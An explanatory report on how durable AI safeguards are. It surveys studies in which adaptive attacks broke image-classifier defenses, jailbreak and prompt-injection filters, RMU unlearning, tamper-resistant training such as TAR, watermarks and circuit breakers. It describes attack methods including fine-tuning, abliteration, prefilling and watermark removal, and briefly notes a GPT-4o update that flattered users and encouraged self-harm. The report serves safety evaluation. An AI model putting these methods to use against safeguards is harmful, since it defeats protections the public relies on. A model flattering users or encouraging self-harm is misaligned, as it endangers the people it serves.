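# How long will an unbroken AI safeguard last? Reasoning from the record of similar defenses

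## What it means to say a safeguard is unbroken

An AI safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop people from misusing an AI model or passing off its output as human work. Developers of large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text and then write text on request) depend on such measures, and researchers keep proposing new ones. Many have no known break, meaning that nobody has published a demonstration that they fail. This is weak evidence of strength, because most earlier defenses of a similar kind also had no known break until capable people attacked them.

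A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can screen inputs and outputs and change the safeguards at any time. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, run and modify. Developers can ship filters with an open-weight model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially switch them off. A protection therefore has to be built into the weights to keep working after the download.

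### Four kinds of safeguard

Unlearning is an attempt to remove something a finished model has learned, such as knowledge useful for making a biological weapon. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for a strict sense, in which the developer names a set of training documents and the method succeeds if the new model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without them. Safety researchers mostly use the word more loosely, for any procedure that lowers a model's score on dangerous questions and leaves its other abilities intact. Ideally, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the capability should stay gone under attempts to extract it, in foreign languages and after a little further training.

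Tamper resistance deals with changes people make to a model after they download it. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples, to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes tamper-resistant training as trying to make removing the safeguard take work closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. One common approach simulates the attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights until the simulated attack makes little progress.

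Watermarking lets people recognize machine-made text, images or sound. The software that generates the output adds a pattern too faint for people to notice, and a detector later looks for it. Developers control that software when they host the model, but users control it when they run an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues warn that users can also remove a watermark built into the weights.

Representation-level defenses act on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer. Training changes the model so that on a dangerous topic these numbers turn into noise or move away from the states that would lead to a useful reply. Because the defense responds to what the model is computing rather than the wording of the request, rephrasing the request should not get around it.

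These categories overlap. RMU, probably the best-known unlearning method for hazardous knowledge, works by disturbing the model's activations, so Yoon and colleagues class it as obfuscation. The label matters because it implies how durable the safeguard is. A model whose knowledge has been scrambled may still contain all of it for an attacker to recover, unlike a model that never learned it.

### What counts as a break

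A claim that a safeguard works is a claim that it works against a particular attacker. The threat model describes that attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses that grew out of work on image recognition, treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without it no experiment could properly contradict the claim. For language models, access usually matters most. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between attackers who see only the model's answers, those who also see the model's probabilities for each word, and those who have the complete model and can inspect its internal states. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has complete access.

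A threat model should not assume that the attacker is ignorant of the defense. Cryptographers have followed this rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, since the nineteenth century. It leads to the idea of an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it targets. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defender has completely specified the defense, and that only the threat model restricts. If the defender then changes the defense, the testing has to start again with an attack that takes the change into account.

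A break is a demonstration that a safeguard fails within the threat model its designers claimed it could withstand. Carlini and colleagues strictly require the failure to fall within that threat model. Suppose the designers of an image classifier claim that it withstands alterations up to a certain size, measured in a certain way. Someone who defeats it with another type of alteration has learned something useful about the classifier but has not broken the defense.

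RMU is a hard case for this rule. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) recovered most of the hazardous knowledge that RMU had apparently removed, but it assumed full access to the model. RMU's own threat model assumed an attacker who could only send queries, and its developers had already reported that fine-tuning undid the protection. On the strict reading, then, much of what the 2024 paper did falls outside RMU's claim. But a developer who publishes the weights gives everybody the access that the attack needs. Anyone who hears that a safeguard is unbroken should therefore check whether the threat model in the paper covers the attackers that the released model will meet.

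Breaks also vary in severity. Someone may get one harmful answer out of a model after many attempts and find that the trick works for no other question. A reliable method is much more serious, because other people can copy it and apply it to new requests. A method that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a domain is called a universal jailbreak. A safeguard can also fail but still make an attack take more effort or money than it would with no safeguard.

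*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for tampering attacks, scored models from 0 to 1 on how fully they complied with harmful requests after an attack. Against a deliberately weak fine-tuning attack (at most 64 training steps, with harmful material making up 2 percent of the data), careful tuning of a defense named Booster cut the score on one open-weight model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the attack, no configuration of the two defenses in this experiment kept the score below 0.82. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that several of the defenses in *TamperBench* were designed with weaker attackers in mind, so whether Booster counts as broken depends on what its designers promised.

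Tamper resistance may only ever make safeguards harder to remove. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can aim only to make the job sufficiently onerous. Nasr and colleagues, who write about defenses against malicious prompts, hold that a defense that fails after 24 hours of attack by a cluster of graphics processors is nowhere near as secure as a good cipher. The two positions are compatible, since needing a day on a cluster will deter a casual attacker but not a government. A claim of tamper resistance is hard to test unless it specifies how much work an attacker would have to do.

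Whether a safeguard counts as broken also depends on how capable the model remains after the attack, because a compliant but incapable model is of little use to the attacker. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, doubt that anyone can yet measure well whether a tampered model has gained a harmful skill and kept its usefulness. Hossain and colleagues adopt the convention of counting only attacks that lower the model's score on a general knowledge test by 10 percent or less. A different cut-off would somewhat change which safeguards count as broken.

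### Four histories behind the same clean record

"Unbroken" means here that no break is publicly known, whatever the reason. At least four histories end in that same state.

The safeguard may be unbroken because it is durable. In that case, able people have studied its design, built attacks specifically against it, and failed. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, and nobody can run every attack. The best available substitute is evidence that adaptive attackers tried hard and failed, and only this history gives a good reason to trust the safeguard.

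A safeguard may be unbroken because nobody capable has tried to break it. A serious attack takes skill and time, and many papers never attract one. Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses against tampering, and Hossain and colleagues reimplemented seven of them for their comparison. Testing before release is also inconsistent. Casper and colleagues surveyed leading open-weight models and knew of only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of adversarial fine-tuning before release.

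A safeguard may be unbroken because people have tried only weak or generic attacks. Nasr and colleagues complain that evaluators of language-model defenses tend to reuse fixed lists of prompts that fooled earlier models, or to run off-the-shelf search algorithms with little computing power. For example, earlier tests had found RMU resistant to GCG, an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply. Łucki and colleagues adapted GCG to the way RMU works and recovered a substantial part of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

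A similar gap appears in work on tampering. Designers often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the best result Casper and colleagues could find under testing by outsiders was several hundred fine-tuning steps. The comparison is rough because one step can process many examples. Still, designers who test their own work can stop too early.

Finally, someone may have broken the safeguard and kept quiet. A person who wants to misuse a model gains nothing by publishing the method. With open weights, the developer would not notice either, because, as Tse and colleagues stress, developers can no longer observe what people do with a model after release or trace misuse to its source. Developers of hosted models often patch them against new attacks without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues describe, so the public may never learn of the failure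 or the repair. It is nearly impossible to know how common silent breaks are, so it makes sense to allow for them without putting a confident number on their frequency.

A literature search finds no published break in any of the four cases, but the safeguards' chances of lasting differ greatly. A safeguard that has survived a year of expert attack may well survive another, while one that nobody has examined could be broken within hours once someone tries.

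### Methods and systems, months and effort

The question "how long will it last?" has a different meaning for a published method than for a hosted system. A published method is fixed, so its lifetime is the time until someone first breaks it. Once someone shows how to defeat it, the result applies permanently to every copy of every model that relies on it. The designers can release an improved version, but that is a new method with its own record.

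The operators of a hosted system can repair it each time someone breaks it, so the time between breaks and the speed of repair both matter. A hosted system that failed every month and recovered within hours might still serve its purpose well enough. A safeguard inside downloaded weights would not recover from even one such failure, because the developer can't repair copies that other people already hold.

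Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases, though the fault was bad behavior and not a broken safeguard. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can publish corrected weights, but only those who choose to install them will get the correction, and someone intent on misuse will keep the old copy.

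A safeguard's age is also ambiguous. It can mean calendar time since publication, or it can mean attack effort, the skilled hours, queries, computing or money that people have spent trying to break the safeguard. The two may be almost unrelated, since a method can go unread for two years or attract a great deal of effort in a week. A single run of the GCG attack usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, about a quarter of a million queries, to find one short string of text.

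It is also often hard to say how much attack an unbroken safeguard has withstood, because researchers have no agreed unit for effort and report it in steps, tokens or computing. Resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning can be less impressive than it sounds, since according to Casper and colleagues an attack of that size may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### A method with six months behind it

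From here on, this report uses an invented but ordinary example. A research group published a tamper-resistance method for open-weight models six months ago. The threat model is an attacker who has the weights, knows how the method works and can fine-tune the model up to a stated budget. The safeguard held in the group's own tests. Nobody has since published a successful or failed attempt to break it, so we know the method has been public for six months but not how much effort has gone into attacking it.

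A developer now wants to protect a capable model with this method and publish the weights online, after which no one can recall them. How likely is the method to still be unbroken in one year, or in three, and how much should those six months without a reported break raise that probability?

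## How quickly defenses fell in image recognition and language models

The longest relevant record comes from image recognition, where researchers have been publishing and breaking defenses for more than a decade. By 2013 they had found that a change too faint for a person to notice could make an image classifier (a program that names what a picture shows) give the wrong answer. They call the altered picture an adversarial example. In a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed a photograph of a tabby cat that, after such a change, a leading classifier labeled as guacamole with 99 percent confidence. He acknowledged that this mistake endangers nobody, but the problem is easy to define and study, and by his count researchers have written more than nine thousand papers on it.

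Anyone who has the classifier can look for these alterations with gradient descent, the same procedure that trains it. The gradient shows, for every pixel, which direction of change would most increase the classifier's error. The attacker nudges all the pixels that way, trims the result so that the picture stays within an agreed distance of the original, and repeats. One step of the most common version is

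x ← Proj( x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

where x is the picture, y its correct label, L the error, α the size of the step and Proj the trimming. A defense is supposed to make this search fail. Four times, researchers have taken a batch of recent defenses and attacked them one by one.

### Three rounds against image classifiers

By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, so designers turned to detectors that would spot and reject the altered pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them, all published in the preceding year. An attacker who knew about the detector could get past it in all ten cases. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

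Several of the detectors worked against an attacker who ignored them. One caught 98.5 percent of altered handwritten digits. When Carlini and Wagner searched for alterations that would fool both the detector and the classifier, the attack succeeded every time and needed alterations only about 10 percent larger. Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and altered digits. That difference arose because the digits in that collection have blank borders, which attacks tend to smudge, and it disappeared on color photographs.

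The same two researchers, now with Anish Athalye, then tested defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* covers nine whose designers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. It leaves out two that came with a mathematical proof and one whose designers claimed protection only against attackers without such access. The researchers broke six of the nine completely and one partly, and did not break the other two.

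Four of the seven defenses, used on their own, dropped to 0 percent accuracy. One of these resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. Its designers had considered an attack that accounted for many more of the random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The attackers optimized over the whole range of random choices and reduced the accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero. Attacks on the partly broken defense succeeded in 45 percent of attempts.

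The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) dates the attack paper to three months after the defenses, counting from the defenses' conference to the attack's. The attack preprint came out sooner, in February 2018, before the defenses' designers had presented their work at ICLR.

Testing then improved. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write that hardly any defense papers reported an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by early 2020. They picked thirteen defenses from the three main machine-learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and got around all of them. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, recalls that he had expected to find undeniable progress, and that the work took the four of them two months.

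The drop in accuracy under attack varied widely. A defense that passed on only the strongest signals in each layer of the network fell from a claimed 50 percent to 0.16 percent. Another, which combined many classifiers through an error-correcting code, fell from 57 percent to under 5 percent. A third used specially trained detectors, and one of its two versions fell only from a claimed 55 percent to 37 percent. Tramèr and colleagues had initially expected this defense to resist their attacks, because its designers seemed to have done everything right. The designers' only visible error was to test it with an attack that spent effort fooling detectors unnecessarily.

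### Twelve language-model defenses

Language-model defenses have mostly targeted two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads on the user's behalf. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on twelve recent and well-known defenses, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. Three added protective wording to the prompt. Three, including circuit breakers, trained the model on examples of attacks. Four were filters that screen text for signs of an attack, and two relied on a test meant to be hidden from the attacker.

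Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues got success rates above 90 percent against most of the twelve defenses. The rate rose from 2 percent to 96 percent against one defense that trains the model to ignore injected instructions. Two of the prompt-wording defenses had let through as little as 1 percent of a standard set of attacks, and both let through more than 95 percent of the new ones. PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters, failed 71 percent of the time.

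The attackers mostly used automated methods in which one language model proposes a prompt, receives a score for how well it worked, and tries to improve it. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of the defenses and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

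Some of the conditions favored the attackers. The search received the filters' confidence scores as feedback, which an outsider might not see, and it had no tight limit on computing. MELON, one of the hidden-test defenses, depended on the attacker not knowing how it worked, but the search got through 76 percent of the time even without that knowledge, and 95 percent with it. Nasr and colleagues also grant that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. Their results measure how the defenses hold up against a serious effort by capable people, which is what a claim of robustness is about.

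### How much the counts and delays reveal

Together the four studies cover 44 defenses, of which two lived up to their designers' claims.

| Study | Defenses examined | Broken | Typical delay after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, May 2017 | 10 detectors from 7 papers | 10, though 2 still helped on simple images | Under a year |
| *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, February 2018 | 9 | 6 completely, 1 partly | At most three months, conference to conference |
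| Tramèr and colleagues, February 2020 | 13 | 13, a few only in part | Weeks to about two years |
| Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | 12 | 12, most at above 90 percent attack success | Three months to just under two years |

The re-evaluators chose which defenses to attack, so two out of 44 is not the survival rate of defenses in general. This is less of a problem for the first two studies, since each followed a rule that left little room for picking easy targets. The 2018 study is also the only one in which any defense survived. The other two teams picked defenses by hand. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defense they initially selected, but they were looking for instructive cases, and their list did not include plain adversarial training, which had held up in 2018.

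The selection may also have made defenses look stronger than they typically were. Carlini estimated in 2020 that each recent conference had received between fifty and a hundred papers proposing a defense, and he thought many of those that appeared only online had obvious flaws. The defenses in the 2018 and 2020 studies had convinced reviewers. It is hard to say which bias is larger, so the counts are better evidence that failure was common than of its exact frequency.

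The delays call for more caution, because they often depend on when someone tested the defense. The oldest of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study dated from 2018, and the team broke it by running a 2017 attack on the complete defense without further changes. Any competent person could have done the same on the day the paper came out, so the year or more that the defense lasted was no sign of strength. The team had broken five others, all from 2020 papers, by February of that year. These weren't necessarily weaker than the oldest one, and the delay was short because they came out shortly before the team started work.

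A delay in the table can also overstate how long a defense lasted. Another group had already presented a very similar attack on one of the thirteen defenses in 2019, so that defense was publicly broken before the re-evaluation.

Once experts looked, they worked quickly. Thirteen defenses in two months is roughly one every four or five days, and Carlini claimed in his 2024 talk that he could judge a new image defense in two days. He doubted that anyone could judge a language-model defense that fast, and warned alignment researchers that they faced a harder version of the problem. If he is right, a weak language-model defense may stay unbroken longer than a weak image defense simply because testing it takes more work.

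### Why the designers' own tests came out clean

The recurring cause was that designers relied on fixed or generic attacks to test their defenses, as in the tests that had made RMU look resistant to GCG. Even when they tried an adaptive attack, it was often one built for a different defense.

Image defenses could pass such a test by obstructing the search without correcting the classifier's errors. If a defense makes the gradient random, wrong or vanishingly small, gradient descent fails to find adversarial examples and the measured accuracy stays high, but an attacker who searches differently can still find them. Seven of the nine defenses in the 2018 study relied on this effect. Carlini found the same flaw again in 2020, in papers that had argued at length that their defenses avoided it.

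Sometimes the designers had stopped their attacks too early. One of the thirteen defenses from 2020 used several classifiers that voted on each picture and were trained to disagree about the wrong answers. Its designers reported 48 percent accuracy after running the attack for ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues made each step three times as large, accuracy dropped to 26 percent. Running 250 steps lowered it to 10 percent, and repeating the attack and adding a second type of search lowered it to zero.

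In his talk, Carlini demonstrated an even simpler failure in a defense that had appeared that year at IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference. The classifier got 92 percent of ordinary pictures right. When he ran the designers' own attack on a sample of pictures, accuracy rose to 100 percent, even though the attack was supposed to cause errors. He guessed that the search was going the wrong way and reversed it by changing one character in the code, which brought accuracy down to 5 percent.

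He did not name the defense, but it was probably SABRE, which appeared at the same conference in the same year. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, describes how correcting one line of the original test code reduced SABRE's accuracy under attack to 0 percent. The designers revised the defense three times. Each revision could briefly have been described as having no known break, until another one-line change to the test broke it. The last change was a single minus sign.

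Carelessness is at most part of the explanation. Carlini points out that someone who has spent six months building a defense has little reason to try hard to break it, since success would leave them with nothing to publish. Few reviewers know how to check such work. A good attack also takes time, and no one requires the designer to spend it.

Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made the field's problems harder to solve and to evaluate, when progress had been slow even on the toy problem of altered pictures. Automated attacks on text are slower and less reliable than gradient descent on images, which helps explain why researchers rely on old prompts to test defenses. Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of language-model defenses strictly worse than that of image defenses a decade earlier.

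### The defenses that held

The more important of the two survivors from 2018 is adversarial training. At each step of training, the designers' program attacks the current version of the classifier and then teaches it to label the altered pictures correctly. As a formula, the training looks for the classifier settings θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where δ is any alteration within the agreed limit. The inner part is the attacker looking for the worst alteration, and the outer part is the designer making that worst case as harmless as possible.

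The 2018 team tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten categories, and allowed each color value to change by about 3 percent of its range. The attack reduced accuracy to 47 percent, which was consistent with the designers' claims. Several of the other defenses scored zero under the same limit. Still, a classifier that gets more than half of the altered pictures wrong is hardly secure, and the protection carries over poorly to other kinds of alteration. The second defense to survive, a variant of the same method, did so partly because its designers claimed only 16 percent accuracy at about half the 3 percent limit, where ordinary adversarial training kept over 70 percent.

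Some of the robustness that remained after the 2020 attacks also came from adversarial training. One defense, which blended each picture with others before classifying it, had a claimed accuracy under attack of about 57 percent. The new attack cut that to 43.9 percent, only slightly more than the 42.5 percent that the underlying adversarially trained classifier scored without blending. Another defense, which deleted and reconstructed parts of each picture, scored 32 percent when combined with adversarial training, while adversarial training alone scores over 40 percent.

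Certified defenses come with a proof that no alteration below a certain size can change the classifier's answer. In randomized smoothing, for example, the classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and chooses the majority label. The size of the majority determines how large an alteration the answer will withstand, with a small statistical chance of error. Adversarial training survived the 2018 team's attacks, but the team did not attack the two certified defenses at ICLR. Confidence in those defenses rests on the proof, which covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as the alteration is of the type and within the size that the proof specifies.

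The rules of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, reflect these lessons. They discourage defenses that use randomness or run an optimization loop while classifying, except those with provable guarantees, because these techniques often only make the gradient harder to follow. The organizers test entries with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks from 2020, and also welcome adaptive attacks from outsiders.

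In 2020 the best CIFAR-10 scores under attack had been rising so steadily that a straight line would have reached around 90 percent by 2024. Carlini told his audience that they had leveled off instead. In a copy of the leaderboard that he used in about 2024, the best entry was a 2023 model trained with 50 million additional synthetic images. Its accuracy was 71.07 percent under attack and 93.27 percent on unaltered pictures. The best entry from 2024 reached 69.71 percent under attack. These scores are a real improvement on the 47 percent of 2018, but a slow one for a problem that thousands of papers have addressed. The copy doesn't include later entries, which may have raised the record by 2026.

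Adversarial training and randomized smoothing survived in image recognition, but Carlini (2024) noted in *Making Adversarial ML Practical* that the largest models used neither. None of the twelve language-model defenses was equivalent to them. Three involved training on attacks, but Nasr and colleagues compare these to early image defenses that trained on weak or ready-made alterations and quickly failed. In image recognition, training on attacks gave meaningful robustness only when the training program searched for new attacks as the classifier improved, and then only against the kinds of attack it had searched for.

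## How long unlearning, tamper resistance, watermarks and representation-level defenses have lasted

The group studies date a break by when a team happened to run its tests. Tracking individual safeguards from publication to first break gives better dates and more detail about what failed. These dates still need careful interpretation, because some designers reported an attack that beat their own method, and some attackers used more access than the designers had planned for.

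### Unlearning

Li, Pan and colleagues introduced RMU in March 2024, in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They published it together with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is close to what a weapon-builder would need but not itself dangerous. RMU trains the model on hazardous and ordinary text at once, and minimizes

average over hazardous text of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · average over ordinary text of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

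where h(x) stands for the model's activations on a text x, h₀(x) for the activations before unlearning, u for a fixed random direction, c for how far to push, and α for how much weight to give to ordinary behavior. The first part drives the activations on hazardous topics toward something meaningless, and the second keeps everything else as it was.

In September 2024 Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU model on ten samples of text unrelated to the hazardous topics. Its accuracy on the hazardous questions rose to 61.6 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent, and its score on a general knowledge test fell by less than two percentage points. The same attack raised accuracy to 52.7 percent on a model treated with another unlearning method and to 57.0 percent on one given a form of safety training. Ten unrelated samples can't teach a model virology, so most of the knowledge must still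 have been in the model after unlearning.

Deeb and Roger reached a similar conclusion a month later in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They gave the attacker some of the facts that a model was supposed to have lost, then measured how well fine-tuning on them restored other facts that could not be guessed from the first set. The attack recovered 88 percent of the model's pre-unlearning accuracy. This is a better test than retraining on the missing material, because a model that had lost the other facts could not recover them from this fine-tuning.

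Both attacks required access to the weights, so they fell outside RMU's threat model. But by then RMU had already failed against people who could only send queries. In August 2024, five months after RMU was published, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues) reported that people had recovered biosecurity knowledge from unlearned models by conversing with them over several turns.

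### Tamper resistance

RepNoise, published in May 2024, trains a model so that its activations on harmful material look like random noise, which should leave little harmful information for an attacker to recover by fine-tuning. The appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024) already reports attacks that defeat it. One used 10,000 harmful examples and larger training steps than the main experiments, and left the model with a harmfulness score of 0.74. The result also depended heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. At the same step size, the defense held for three passes through the harmful data with one seed but failed within a single pass with another.

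Outside researchers confirmed the weakness in August 2024, when Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues found in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that RepNoise did not withstand their tests. More than two years later, its results still varied widely with the seed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports harmfulness scores for RepNoise of 15.74, 44.35 and 36.91 on three seeds under one attack, while a newer method called BECON stayed between 24.57 and 27.47. A test on a single seed would have ranked RepNoise well ahead of BECON if it used the first seed and well behind if it used either of the others.

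The main subject of the August 2024 paper was a new method, TAR. It resembles the adversarial training that survived in image recognition, except that the simulated attacker alters the model's weights instead of a picture. The training looks for weights θ that achieve

min over θ of [ average over simulated attacks A of L_harm(A(θ)) + λ · L_ordinary(θ) ]

where A(θ) is the model after an attack, L_harm measures how far the attack succeeded, L_ordinary measures the damage to normal use, and λ balances the two. In an early version the model learned to frustrate the attacker only for the first few simulated steps, after which the attack recovered quickly. Tamirisa and colleagues changed the loss so that the attack failed along its whole simulated length. They then tested TAR with up to 26 attacks, some of which they had added after those attacks broke intermediate versions. By the standards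 of the field this was a serious effort, and TAR did far better than the 12 safeguards they compared it with.

TAR's reported resistance to tampering lasted four months. In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the attacks on TAR and RepNoise with small variations in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), changing the random seed, the training software, the schedule of step sizes, the prompt format or the data could overturn the original conclusions. None of these changes required a new idea, and an attacker would make some of them by accident just by using different software.

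Three studies from 2026 suggest that newer defenses share the problem. In February, Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering attack on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. On every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on their scale from 0 to 1 while preserving most of the model's general ability. Five of the models had added defenses, including TAR and circuit breakers. The team tested these using weights released by the defenses' designers, so a faulty copy can't explain the failures.

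In May, Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defenses against malicious fine-tuning, twelve of them from 2025 or later. Most try to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. The rest let it learn but try to make its general ability collapse as it does. The team tested six defenses on four models at three step sizes, for 72 runs in total. They deliberately used a plain attack and varied only its length, up to three passes through 9,000 harmful examples.

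All 72 models ended more harmful than they began. Even a strong defense might allow a small increase, but harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the largest steps on one Llama model, all six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, a defense named VAA kept harmfulness low on one of the four models throughout, and in several runs the model became harmful only by losing general ability, which some of the defenses were partly meant to ensure.

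Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, attacked TAR and SEAM with two known techniques that require no fine-tuning. Abliteration edits the weights to remove an internal direction associated with refusing, and prefilling starts the model's answer with a few compliant words. SEAM is a 2025 method meant to make a model self-destruct under harmful fine-tuning. On a SEAM-protected Llama model with 8 billion parameters, abliteration raised the share of harmful requests answered from 2 percent or less to between 73 and 96 percent on three sets of requests.

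TAR resisted better, though its figures are less certain. On the first set of requests, the success rate rose from 5 to 26 percent. On the third, Kuo and colleagues report 33 percent in one place and 77 percent in another for what seems to be the same attack. They also counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked, which makes the attack look more effective, but ten variants chosen in advance achieved on average 85 percent of the full effect.

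Tamirisa and colleagues claimed protection only against fine-tuning, so on the strict definition abliteration didn't break TAR. But for anyone who has the weights, abliteration takes fewer resources than fine-tuning.

At least one newer tamper-resistance method, PATCHER (June 2026), has no known break. Like TAR, it simulates attacks during training, but it uses stronger ones. Its designers tested it against four categories of adaptive attack, including changes to the training settings and to the attacker's objective. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that PATCHER kept its lead over other methods as the fine-tuning got longer. These are good tests, but TAR's designers had also run many good tests before it was broken.

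### Watermarks

A watermark on a picture has to survive ordinary handling, such as cropping and compression, and deliberate attempts to remove it. StegaStamp, from 2019, hides a message that a detector can read even from a photograph of a printed copy. Tree-Ring, from May 2023, puts a ring-shaped pattern into the random noise an image generator starts from, so the mark affects the whole composition and not just the fine detail.

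Kassis and Hengartner described an attack on both in *UnMarker*, first posted in May 2024. It alters the finished image without access to the detector or knowledge of the watermarking scheme. It reduced the best detection rate for watermarks of this kind, which change an image's structure, to 43 percent. StegaStamp's five years probably overstate its strength, because few people had a reason to remove such watermarks before AI image generators became popular.

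Erasing the Invisible, a public contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, invited people to remove watermarks from pictures with as little visible damage as possible. They knew which watermarking method had been used in only one of the two tracks. The winning team, Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, reported removing 95.7 percent of the watermarks with negligible loss of quality, mostly by having other AI models redraw the pictures. Such models are widely available, so removal at this level doesn't require a laboratory.

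There is also a theoretical reason to expect watermarks to be broken. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can check whether an output is a good response to the prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough, and that repeating them many times can lead efficiently from any good response to the whole range of others.

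The attacker starts with the marked output, makes a random change, keeps it if the result is still good, and repeats. After enough steps the output is close to a random draw from all good responses to that prompt. Where the process started no longer matters, and neither does the secret key that determined the mark. The detector must rarely react to unmarked work, or it would be useless, so

chance of detection after the attack ≤ false-alarm rate + ε

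where ε is how far the result still is from such a random draw. It shrinks as the number of steps grows. The attacker never needs to know the key or the scheme.

Whether the result applies in practice depends mostly on the second assumption. If a prompt has only a few good responses, or small changes can't turn one into another without producing bad ones along the way, the argument fails. Nobody has proved that real images and texts meet the assumptions. But Zhang and colleagues used this attack to remove the watermarks of three language-model schemes with a minor loss of quality, so the assumptions seem to hold well enough in at least some cases. They also expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy, because better AI models judge quality better. The theorem doesn't rule out watermarks that catch people who make no effort to remove them.

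SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, is the hardest of these defenses to judge. Google introduced it for images in August 2023 and published the version for text in *Nature* in October 2024. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2025 that UnMarker had removed SynthID from 79 percent of the images its developers tried, and that Google disputed the figure. Google had kept the workings of the image detector private, so it was difficult for anyone else to check the claim. That secrecy may also partly explain why SynthID has fewer known breaks than academic schemes whose code anyone can run.

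### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues published a defense called circuit breakers in June 2024. It trains the model to keep its activations on ordinary text unchanged and to make those on harmful text orthogonal to the original ones, so that the model becomes incoherent before it can finish a harmful answer. They reported that this worked against many attacks not used in training, including attacks on the model's internal representation of the prompt.

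The second part of the claim lasted a month. In July 2024 Schwinn and Geisler, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the designers' own attack on those internal representations. The modified attack succeeded 100 percent of the time, more than 80 percentage points above the rate in the original test. It requires access to the model's weights, so the result is little evidence about the safety of a hosted model.

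Circuit breakers have a mixed record against attackers limited to text. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes an automated generator of nonsense strings. With 200 attempts per request, it got past circuit breakers on none of 100 requests in one set and on 10 of 520 in another. But the strings had been tuned to the undefended version of the model, so the attack was not adaptive. The people who had recovered knowledge from unlearned models in August 2024 succeeded against circuit breakers more than 70 percent of the time by talking to the model over several turns. Automated prompts later broke them too, in the October 2025 group study.

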